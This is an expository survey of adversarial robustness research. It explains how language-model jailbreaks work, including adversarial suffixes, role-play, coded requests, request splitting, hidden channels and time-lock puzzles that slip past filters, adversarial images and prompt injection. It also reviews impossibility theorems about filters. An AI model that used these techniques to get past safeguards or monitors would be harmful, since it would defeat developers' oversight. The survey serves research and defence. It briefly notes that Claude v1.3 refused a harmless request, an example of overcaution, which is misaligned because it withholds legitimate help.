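These attacks target weaknesses that people share, so they would miss any peculiar to one viewer. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) takes a step towards individual attacks, using images generated near the boundaries between a network's classes. Adjusting a model to one person's answers improved its predictions by about 2%, and the researchers used such models to select images meant to steer particular people's answers. But these images are ambiguous, so steering someone's answer to them is much easier than changing their answer to a clear photograph.

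In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues measured how much it matters whether an attack targets the system being tested. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' labels. Each of four networks matched people's choices only 49% to 51% of the time on pictures aimed at it, compared with 65% to 72% on pictures aimed at the other networks. The majority answer among the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

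The four low scores had to average 50%, because the two targeted networks always gave opposite answers. A network that shared people's category boundaries could still have scored about 86%, with the others scoring lower, but none came close. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people may look consistent partly because nobody has targeted any of them individually. Their pictures were not small alterations of photographs, so the low scores don't measure robustness to changes of limited size.

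### Experience and computation

If people are more robust than networks, the reason could be the data people learn from, how their brains compute or what they learn to do. Veerabadran and colleagues list four possibilities: richer experience, varied goals besides classification, explicit knowledge of three-dimensional structure, and feedback connections. They cite experiments in which each of these, or something like it, made networks more robust.

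Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, found that a few hundred examples with random noise helped people recognize new noisy pictures from the same categories. But people were already quite robust before this training, and random noise is a much weaker test than an adversarial attack.

Other researchers have copied features of the brain into networks. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, networks became more robust when they were also trained to bring their internal features closer to recorded human brain activity, and later visual regions helped more than earlier ones. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding random variation like that in biological neurons also reduces vulnerability,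 but somewhat lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Athalye and colleagues found that randomness had made networks look more robust than they were in several of the defence tests they re-examined, so gains of this kind are convincing only if they hold up under attacks designed to account for the randomness.

### What human vision refutes

Human vision is good evidence against the existence claim at small budgets. On ordinary photographs, people with time to look have kept the original label under nearly all the changes tried, at budgets where standard networks fail almost completely. This isn't proof, because every attack on people has been indirect, and attacks using better stand-ins for human vision have already found much larger effects. The evidence is also weaker for tiny pictures, since people misread some of the CIFAR-10 images that fool the best networks at 8/255. For these pictures,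 human vision is evidence against the claim that every classifier must fail on most of them, but not against an accuracy limit somewhat below 100%. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, people are not a counterexample under the corrupted-instance definition.

Human vision does not refute the data claim, because nobody has shown that a person's robustness could come from a dataset of practical size. If people are robust, though, part of the computation claim is wrong, because a robust classifier can fit inside a human brain and answer within about a second, so it need not be infeasibly large or slow. Finding such a classifier could still take infeasible computation, since evolution may have done much of the search.

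Human vision leaves the training claim untouched, because people do not learn by minimizing classification error on a fixed set of labelled photographs.

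## Whether these arguments explain jailbreaks of language models

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak gets a model to help with them anyway. Some researchers have applied the explanations for image attacks to jailbreaks. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), for example, lists non-robust features among the possible causes. But the arguments about images rely on a distance between inputs, changes too small to alter the correct answer, a correct answer that people agree on, and a distribution that the data come from. Text often lacks one or more of these.

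### Distances between texts

The geometric theorems are informative only if a small change to the input leaves the correct answer unchanged. The simplest measure of distance between two texts is the number of words that differ, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and a paraphrase can change nearly every word without changing the meaning. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to norms and edit distance.

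Suppose anyway that counting changed words were good enough, and that the words in a text were independent of each other, which they are not. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues for inputs with independent parts would then apply. If a model failed on 1% of 1,000-word texts, changing 96 words would be enough to turn 99% of such texts into ones it fails on. For 100-word texts, 31 changes would be enough. Someone who can replace about a third of a request can change what is being requested, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing of interest about short requests.

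Taking questions after his talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that language models might be a lot easier to defend than image classifiers because their inputs have far fewer dimensions. An image classifier takes in about a million continuous numbers, he said, while a text model might take in a thousand words, each one of 100,000 possible tokens (words and word fragments). The geometric theorems partly support this, because their guarantees weaken as the number of dimensions falls, but a model that also accepts pictures loses the advantage altogether. Even with few dimensions, the number of possible inputs can be vast. A thousand tokens can form 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts, more than the 10³⁷⁸⁰ changes an attacker can make to a CIFAR-10 picture at the usual budget.

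A more basic difficulty is that a jailbreaker has no reason to stay close to any particular text. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that instructions for building explosives are unacceptable whatever the request looked like, so there is no correct label to preserve by limiting changes to the request.

The theorems show that most inputs have an error nearby, but an attacker who can write any text can use an error anywhere. For this attacker, jailbreaks are unavoidable if every model has at least one such error. A model that refuses everything has none, so the claim can hold only for models that must also stay useful.

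### Data, computation and size

In the two-cloud task of Schmidt and colleagues, the attacker starts from new examples that come from the same distribution as the training examples, and enough training examples solve the problem. A jailbreaker can instead choose a kind of text that safety training left out, and more examples of the kinds it included may not help. Rando and colleagues add that a held-out test set from the same distribution hardly exists any more, since developers train on vast, overlapping collections of text and rarely publish them. Jailbreaks may still reflect a shortage of data, but the shortage is of whole kinds of text, which the formulas for robust learning don't measure.

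Bubeck and colleagues and Degwekar and colleagues constructed tasks for which a precisely defined robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find it. For jailbreaks, nobody has defined the function to be learned. In his talk, Carlini asked for a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for a bomb and 0 otherwise, and said he did not know how to write one. Safe behaviour might be computationally hard to learn, but proving it would require a mathematical definition of safe behaviour.

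The law of robustness requires a way to measure distance between inputs, and it applies to models that have memorized the noise in their training labels. Language models turn each token into a list of numbers, and the distance between those lists can be measured. But someone who types text can reach only the points that correspond to real tokens, so sharp changes in the model's output between those points may never matter. Large language models also usually train on many more tokens than they have weights, so they are unlikely to have memorized most of the noise. Finally, the law allows larger models to be more robust, whereas some jailbreaks work only on models large enough to process them correctly.

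### Two gaps in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, explained jailbreaks by the way developers train language models. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which is called pretraining. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues proposed that safety training fails in two ways:

- *Competing objectives*: the model has learned to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other.
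- *Mismatched generalization*: pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so the model has abilities that it never learned to use safely.

As an example of competing objectives, Wei and colleagues cite a training method that rewards good answers but penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Without its additional term for predicting ordinary text, the method looks for the model π that maximizes

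E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here r is the reward for giving answer y to request x, π₀ is the earlier model, KL measures how far π has moved from it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The exact solution is a standard result:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Training therefore multiplies the earlier odds of helping rather than refusing by exp(−Δ/β), where Δ is the extra reward for refusing. Suppose Δ/β is 5. If the earlier model was equally likely to help or refuse, the trained model helps 0.7% of the time. If the wording of a request made the earlier model a thousand times more likely to help than to refuse, the trained model helps 87% of the time, which is a failure from competing objectives. With mismatched generalization, safety training never covered requests of a certain form, so Δ is effectively close to zero and the model keeps its earlier odds. Real training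 only approximates this solution, but the formula shows how a model can refuse ordinary harmful requests almost every time and still comply with unusual ones.

This account covers many jailbreaks that no geometric theorem predicts, since those theorems have no terms for helpfulness, characters or languages. Persuasion often works by presenting a harmful request as education or research. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes this as competing objectives because it appeals to the model's training to be helpful. Role-play exploits the model's training in following detailed instructions about a character. A request in a rare language can succeed because the model learned the language in pretraining but saw few refusals in it.

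Wei and colleagues also note that jailbreaks bring out a model's abilities rather than causing errors, and that people can usually understand them. A model that answers a translated request may have interpreted it correctly, unlike an image classifier that labels a panda "gibbon".

They tested leading models from the spring of 2023 on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' own safety tests. The table shows how often each model answered these requests.

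| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| One popular role-play attack | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Request in coded form | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one attack tried | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, which worked against the attack in the table but not against coded requests. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, so it may have learned to avoid the format rather than the harm. GPT-3.5 resisted coded requests mainly because it couldn't read them, and 91% of its results were unclear. GPT-4 could read them, which made it more vulnerable.

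Wei and colleagues then tried their three strongest attacks on 317 other requests, which they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one attack succeeded on 96% of the requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

The evidence for their explanation is indirect, because they could not inspect these models or their training. They tested it by altering the part of an attack that should matter if the explanation is right. On GPT-4, the success rate fell from 22% to 6% in one such test and from 25% to zero in another. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* also reports support for mismatched generalization, from a model that resisted attacks separately but not in combination. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the explanation as a prominent hypothesis and the specific reasons for these failures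 as poorly understood. One weakness is that almost any jailbreak fits one of the two categories after the fact, and neither category predicts how often a new attack will succeed.

Wei and colleagues called jailbreaks "inherent to how models are currently trained". This is a contingent vulnerability, since a different kind of training could remove it. They argued that larger models and more data would not be enough by themselves, and that developers might have to build human values into pretraining and use safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

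### Meaningless text that transfers

One kind of jailbreak closely resembles the attack on the panda. A program searches for a short string of text that looks like gibberish to people but makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. The string doesn't change what the request means, so the correct response is the same with or without it. If the change to the original request is limited to, say, 20 added tokens, robust accuracy has a clear definition again. Some strings made for one model also work on others, much as image attacks transfer between classifiers.

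Adversarial strings transfer between language models less reliably than early results suggested. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested such strings on 13 openly available models. On three of the models, strings made for other models did not increase harmful answers. Strings made for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-weight version, and vice versa. The most resistant models had learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, while models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples were much easier to jailbreak.

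This suggests that the vulnerability depends heavily on safety training. But programs are poor at searching through text, so a failed search is weak evidence that no effective string exists, and Meade and colleagues did not claim that none does. Later researchers made 100 strings for each of 100 requests and found some that worked across several requests on the smaller Llama 2.

Those researchers, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked inside four models to see why some strings work on many requests. They used a model's *refusal direction*, v, which is its average internal activity on harmful requests minus its average activity on harmless ones. Let a(x) be the model's activity on input x. The strength of its internal refusal signal is then

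s(x) = a(x) · v

A string was more likely to work on other requests the more it reduced s, and requests that started with a low s were easier to jailbreak. Changes in other directions mattered less, and their effect varied by model. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a string that worked on one would work on the other.

The signal s is much like a non-robust feature because it separates harmful from harmless requests on ordinary inputs, yet a meaningless string can weaken it. One string can work on unrelated requests because the same signal helps control refusal in all of them. However, non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues belong to the data, whereas s belongs to a particular model. The signal could explain transfer between models only if different models developed similar signals.

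Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) provide the closest test of this idea in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They ran 33 kinds of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests with 20 open models. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and listed each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's internal representation. They scored similarity as the share of neighbour pairs that the two models had in common. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other fairly well. Jailbreaks also transferred strongly between some dissimilar models, so strong transfer does not require similar representations.

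Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts. In one pair, this raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model became more likely to work on the model it imitated, although the imitating model had not been trained on the other's answers to harmful requests. They concluded that the success of jailbreaks reflects a flaw in how models represent text, and not merely safety training that generalizes badly.

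This result resembles the wrong-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network also learned something not visible in its training data. That experiment isolated brittle patterns that help a model classify photographs, but this result does not isolate one that helps a model predict ordinary text. Many of the 33 jailbreaks were also readable, and readable jailbreaks can transfer for simpler reasons than a shared non-robust feature. For example, two models that both understand a rare language but lack safety training in it will fail on the same translated request.

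Two other papers disagree about what the strings reveal. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, applied the features argument to text and found that some strings, but not all, also give harmless answers a recognizable style, such as constant repetition. *AnchorRep* (2026) instead attributes strings that work on many requests to insufficient safety training rather than to a fundamental property of how these models represent text. Its evidence comes largely from the success of its own defence, and such tests by a defence's designers have often proved unreliable. The claim also concerns transfer between requests, while Angell and colleagues studied transfer between models, so *AnchorRep* and Angell's group could both be right. Shared representations probably contribute to transfer, but it is unclear whether they contain non-robust features in the original sense.

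### Problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and three colleagues argue that security research on language models is in a worse position than image research was. Two of those colleagues, Carlini and Tramèr, had broken many of the image defences. A 2026 version of the paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

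Jailbreaks are hard to define even when people agree on what is harmful. If someone pastes in a dangerous text and asks a model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the person has learned nothing. Researchers have no common standard for excluding such cases.

Jailbreaks are harder to prevent than adversarial images because adversarial training, the best-tested defence for images, has no good equivalent for language models. Adversarial training needs an automatic attack that can find nearly the worst permitted input at every step. Gradients are a poor guide for attacks on text, because an attacker has to swap whole tokens instead of making tiny adjustments. People still found better jailbreaks than programs did, often through conversation, personas or social pressure. Developers can therefore train against known attacks, but they have no reliable way to generate the worst ones.

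Evaluations usually rely on another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. This judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, and an attack that fools the defended model may fool the judge too. A defence that used the same judge to block answers would automatically get a perfect score. Judges vary greatly in reliability. Ball and colleagues found that theirs agreed with people 98.65% of the time, while Schwinn and colleagues cite tests in which judges did only slightly better than guessing.

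Schwinn and colleagues point out that text research has also lost a check. An image attack with no limit on how much it changes the image should always succeed, so if a defence survives one, the test must be faulty. Automatic attacks on language models can fail even without a limit, so researchers learn little when they fail. In 2025, attackers who adapted their methods to each defence defeated most of the published language-model defences they tested. Carlini had expected evaluation to be the main obstacle, even if text's fewer dimensions made the problem itself easier. He said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but doubted that anyone could do so for a language model.

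Rando and colleagues also consider a reason for optimism, which is that preventing jailbreaks may be simpler than classifying images because some outputs are unacceptable in any context. They argue, though, that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions, so a developer would still have to define which combinations of answers to prevent. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, which developers can also measure by how many hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak. But they see this as better average performance, and they see little improvement in worst-case security.

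For scientific work, they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, and mention jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length addition as one possibility. Solving that problem would not protect a model against persuasion or translation, but researchers could measure their progress, as they did with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

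## Impossibility arguments made for language models

Several groups have proved theorems about language models directly, instead of adapting those for images. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts, so each theorem relies on some other assumption, such as that the model contains a badly behaved component or that the filter protecting the model has far less computing power than the model itself.

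### A badly behaved component

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, wrote this distribution P as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before anyone has typed a prompt. The idea is that a model trained on both abusive and polite text has learned to produce both. A prompt s then acts as evidence about which kind of text is under way. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component become

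α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Suppose α is 1 in 1,000 and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under P₋ as under P₊. Ten sentences multiply the odds of P₋ by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes them about even. The table shows how the weight of P₋ grows.

| Sentences in the prompt | Starting weight 1 in 1,000 | Starting weight 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% |
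| 10 | 50.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51.2% |

The theorem scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and makes two assumptions about P₋. Its average score must be at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. And however long the text gets, each new sentence that P₋ writes must favour P₋ over P₊ by a factor of at least e^β, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Some prompt of

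(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences then brings the average score of the whole model's next sentence below γ + ε. In the example, β is ln 2, and with ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 15 sentences. The proof takes the prompt from P₋ itself. Since text from P₋ shifts the odds by e^(βn) on average over n sentences, at least one such text must shift them that far.

Because α appears only inside a logarithm, this attacker needs just ten more sentences if bad behaviour becomes a thousand times rarer. The attacker needs another ten if the developer samples 1,024 answers and shows only the best. Wolf and colleagues concluded that training that weakens a behaviour without removing it is not safe against adversarial prompts.

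That conclusion requires more than a non-zero probability of bad behaviour. Suppose a model writes a bad sentence one time in a thousand, whatever text came before. No prompt can make it do so more often. It also can't contain a component of the required kind, because a long run of mostly bad sentences is so unlikely that any such component would need to have zero weight. Refusal training therefore violates the theorem's assumption if it teaches a model to return to good behaviour after any prompt, but the theorem still applies if the training only makes the model less likely to start out behaving badly.

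In 2023 at least one trained model behaved much as the theorem predicts. Wolf and colleagues could not extract an ill-behaved component from Llama 2 13B chat, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used the copy's output as prompts for the original. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences. They tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, not dangerous technical help. They also estimated that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the model before safety training, and conjectured that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

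A limit on prompt length would in theory stop the attack. In the example, a limit of five sentences keeps the weight of P₋ at 3%. But if three sentences are enough for the attack, as with Llama 2, the limit would be too short for most ordinary uses. An attacker could also spread the text over a conversation, but would then have to outweigh the model's own well-behaved replies, which count as evidence for P₊.

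Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, extend the impossibility argument to models with filters. They argue that if training changes the probabilities of a model's answers without reducing any to zero, every harmful answer that was possible before remains possible. This is true, but the probability of a harmful answer could be negligible, such as one in 10³⁰. In their experiments, the rate of harmful answers fell as filtering increased, then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence of a nonzero minimum, because they identified harmful answers by keywords, which can flag a refusal that mentions a dangerous subject and miss harmful advice in ordinary words.

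### Harm that a filter cannot recognize

A filter is a separate program that blocks harmful prompts or answers, so it could protect a model even if the model contains an ill-behaved component. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons why filters must fail.

One argument concerns answers that contain computer programs. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour. For example, a program might run another program, A, and then do something harmful. It is harmful only if A finishes, and no procedure can decide for every A whether it will.

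Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, though checking programs is hard in practice too. A filter can also refuse every program it can't verify, which would block all harmful programs but also some harmless ones. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states the limit in this weaker form. That paper cites a reply to the undecidability argument, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). If a program is sure to stop, running it in isolation shows what it does with a particular input, but not with every input.

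Other papers draw broader conclusions from the same branch of mathematics. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify the alignment of a sufficiently general system over unlimited inputs. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, derives limits on guardrails from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. But Rice's theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. It does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe, and developers can choose to build programs that are easy to check.

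Glukhov and colleagues also argue that if a user and a model share a secret code, any innocent sentence could stand for a forbidden one. A filter that sees only the answer and doesn't know the code must then permit every answer or none. Even a model with two permitted answers could leak a forbidden text one bit at a time, although 1,000 characters would take about 8,000 exchanges. The argument assumes that the model applies the code correctly. Glukhov and colleagues also note that the strict result doesn't hold for a filter that reads the request as well as the answer.

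Glukhov and colleagues also argue, as do Rando and colleagues, that a user can split a forbidden request into harmless parts, which a filter that judges each exchange separately would not block. Unlike the argument from undecidability, this one applies to real systems with finite memory, but how much it matters depends on what the user already knows. In the extreme case, the parts are single letters, and a user who can arrange them into a forbidden text already knows the text. Each answer is also correct by itself, so the model has made no mistake under the error-region definition. The fault is in the policy of judging answers separately. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary security measures, such as controlling access and monitoring users.

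### Filters much cheaper than the model

The filters that companies put around language models are usually much smaller than the models, because a large filter would be slow and expensive. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved that such filters cannot protect every model. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a way to write harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless ones.

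The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation, while its creator has a shortcut. In a small example, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 33 each time, and gets 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can divide 2¹⁰ by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20, which leaves a remainder of 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16. With a 600-digit number in place of 33 and a billion squarings, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications. Cryptographers believe that anyone without the factors has to do all the squarings one after another, however many computers they have.

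In the proof, the attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like a string of random bits. Language models normally use random numbers to choose their words, so the attacker can use these bits in their place to generate an innocent-looking prompt. M′ recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A filter without the time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

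M′ is a model built for this purpose, much like the artificial tasks that Degwekar and colleagues built to make robust learning infeasible. A 2025 version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, accepts that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but replies that vulnerabilities cryptographers once considered artificial have later led to real thefts. It also argues that an outside body, such as a regulator, may have to filter a model without seeing its internals, so its filter should work for any model. The theorem rules out a low-compute filter that works for every model, but it doesn't show that a low-compute filter must fail for a particular model whose developer has trained it not to follow hidden instructions.

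Even with M′, a filter on the answers could catch what the filter on the prompts missed. Ball and colleagues note that such a filter is trivial to build if harmful answers are easy to recognize. For harmful answers that are hard to recognize, they proved another impossibility theorem, which covers even filters that use more computation than the model. This time they constructed both the model and the standard of harm. The model hides a message in an innocent-looking answer, and the answer counts as harmful because of that message.

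In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) object that the model and the standard of harm communicate through a hidden channel. Their framework requires that a system first work as intended when nobody is attacking it, and this model does not. They also prove that if a model is reliably helpful under attack and a separate filter reliably recognizes harmless answers under attack, the two together are helpful and harmless. The proof assumes a secure filter and doesn't explain how to build one. They expect the filter to be about as complex as the model, and accept that this may be inevitable.

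Ball and colleagues also tested two small filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma let 79% through. When they disguised the prompts in ways inspired by the theorem, the rates rose to as much as 88% and 92%. But the undisguised prompts contained no puzzles, so the filters missed them because of poor detection, not because of the barrier in the theorem.

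The paper ends by claiming that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. The theorem supports only the narrower claim that a filter may need about as much computation as the model if it has to work for every model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) went further, stating that systems with filters "can never be completely safe".

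### Geometry and smoothness again

Some theorems from 2026 reuse ideas from the image literature. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers a wrapper, a program that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. It assumes that the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, so that similar prompts stay similar, and that the prompts form a connected space, without gaps. Suppose each prompt is a number from 0 to 1 and is unsafe above 0.5. The wrapper leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and a borderline prompt gets through.

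This is a mild limitation by itself. A wrapper that turns every x above 0.5 into 1 − x makes all the unsafe prompts safe except the one exactly on the border. To show that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, the paper also assumes that danger rises faster near the border than the wrapper can reduce it. Real text has gaps because it consists of separate tokens. The theorem also excludes systems that can reject a prompt, as most filters do.

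*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) relies on an even stronger form of smoothness called analyticity, which polynomials and exponentials have. If two analytic functions agree throughout a small region, they agree across the whole connected domain they share. An analytic model therefore can't exactly follow one analytic rule on harmful inputs and a different one on harmless inputs, but it can come extremely close. For example, an S-shaped curve can stay within a billionth of 0 for one group of inputs and within a billionth of 1 for another.

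In a prompt injection attack, a model follows instructions contained in text it should only process, such as an email. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that perfect prevention is impossible when a model represents instructions and data in the same space, with no enforced separation between them. On this argument, the vulnerability depends on the model's design, and a different design could enforce the separation.

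### Existence, cost and usefulness

The strongest image theorems show that every classifier has an adversarial example near almost every input. Most of the theorems for language models show only that a bad prompt exists, and only for a specially built model or for models with a particular property. None of them rules out a system that refuses everything.

They also give little information about how much work an attack takes. Wolf and colleagues come closest, because they give a prompt length and a way to construct the prompt. But the attacker needs a source of text from the ill-behaved component, or a good substitute, and the formula doesn't include the work of obtaining one. The attacker in the proof by Ball and colleagues works quickly, but only against M′.

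It is also unclear how much an attacker gains, because the theorems take the definition of harm as given, so an insult and a working set of dangerous instructions can both count as failures. Wolf and colleagues construct their prompt from the same kind of text that the attacker wants from the model, so it is of limited help to someone who lacks the dangerous knowledge. Prompts that work without that knowledge may exist, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

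The argument about splitting requests comes closest to describing an inherent vulnerability, because a human expert who answered strangers' questions one at a time, without knowing who had asked what before, could give away the same information.

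## Image inputs that jailbreak multimodal models

The arguments about image classifiers fit language models poorly, partly because text consists of discrete tokens. But many language models now also accept images. An attacker can change an image's many thousands of pixel values in small steps, just as in an attack on an image classifier. Researchers can also attack the same multimodal model through text and through images to test how much the type of input matters.

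### From pixels to tokens

In most of the multimodal models in these studies, a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors. A small network called the projector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for tokens, and the language model processes them together with the user's text. Unlike typed text, a picture can produce vectors that match no token, and the language model never encountered such vectors while learning from text.

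Gradients pass through all three parts, so an attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the chance of a particular answer. There are also far more possible pictures than texts that take up the same space in the input. In MiniGPT-4, an early open model, a 224 × 224 pixel picture takes up the space of 32 text tokens. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, counted about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ such pictures, but only 10¹²⁸ texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

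Failure is easier to define here than for most jailbreaks. If a user types a harmful request and attaches an irrelevant picture, the model should refuse whatever the picture's pixels are. Any pixel change that makes it comply is therefore an attack, and the definition doesn't require a perturbation budget (a limit on how much the pixels may change).

### The first demonstrations

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried to make models produce particular toxic words, using full access to the models' weights. They began with two existing text attacks that could add at most 30 tokens. The better one succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model without safety training, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid such output.

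Attacks through pictures succeeded every time on all four versions of three open multimodal models. The attacks had no fixed limit on how much they could change a picture, but the average ℓ2 change was only 0.86 to 3.91, depending on the model. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, these changes are smaller than the 6.1 that the usual ImageNet budget allows in a 224 × 224 picture.

The low success rate on Vicuna did not prove that it was robust to text attacks. Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on GPT-2, using problems they had already solved by brute force, so a solution was known to exist. The better attack solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. They conjectured that a stronger search would also find text that defeated models like Vicuna, and the first gibberish strings that jailbroke several models soon confirmed this.

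Qi and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4 with harmful requests instead of toxic words. MiniGPT-4 adds vision to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights, so the two are identical when there is no picture. The researchers had access to the weights and made one picture to use with every request. In some versions they altered a photograph of a panda within a fixed ℓ∞ budget, and in another they could choose any pixel values. They collected ten answers to each of 40 harmful requests and checked by hand how often the model complied.

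| Input added to the request | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Altered picture, 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Altered picture, 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Picture with no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| 32 tokens of adversarial text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

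The text attack took about 12 times as much computation as the picture attack, did worse in every category than the picture with no limit, and even halved compliance with requests about violence and crime. But the first row shows that MiniGPT-4 often complied without any attack, so its safety training was already weak.

A third model in the study, a version of LLaVA, used a language model with more thorough safety training. On a separate test, it continued 9.2% of provocative prompts with toxic text when given an ordinary picture and 52.3% when given an adversarial one. The safety training had lowered the rate for ordinary pictures but did not protect the model from the attack.

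Qi and colleagues considered adversarial training to require too much computation for models of this size, and it usually assumes small perturbations. Instead, they added noise to each adversarial picture and removed it with a diffusion model. This cut MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic continuations from 54–67% to 30–50%. The rate with an ordinary picture was 35%. However, the attackers had not designed the pictures to survive this treatment, and many image defences that passed such a test later failed against attacks designed to defeat them.

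### Pictures that worked on only one model

Adversarial examples made for one image classifier often fool others, so it seemed likely that pictures made for an open multimodal model would also work on other models. Qi and colleagues found some evidence of this. Pictures made for MiniGPT-4 raised the rate of toxic continuations from 34% to 58% in another model built on Vicuna, but only from 9% to 18% in LLaVA. For each pair of models, they reported the strongest result from several pictures.

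A much larger study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), found almost no transfer. It used more than 40 open models, which combined different vision encoders, language models and training data. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how useful the models' answers were.

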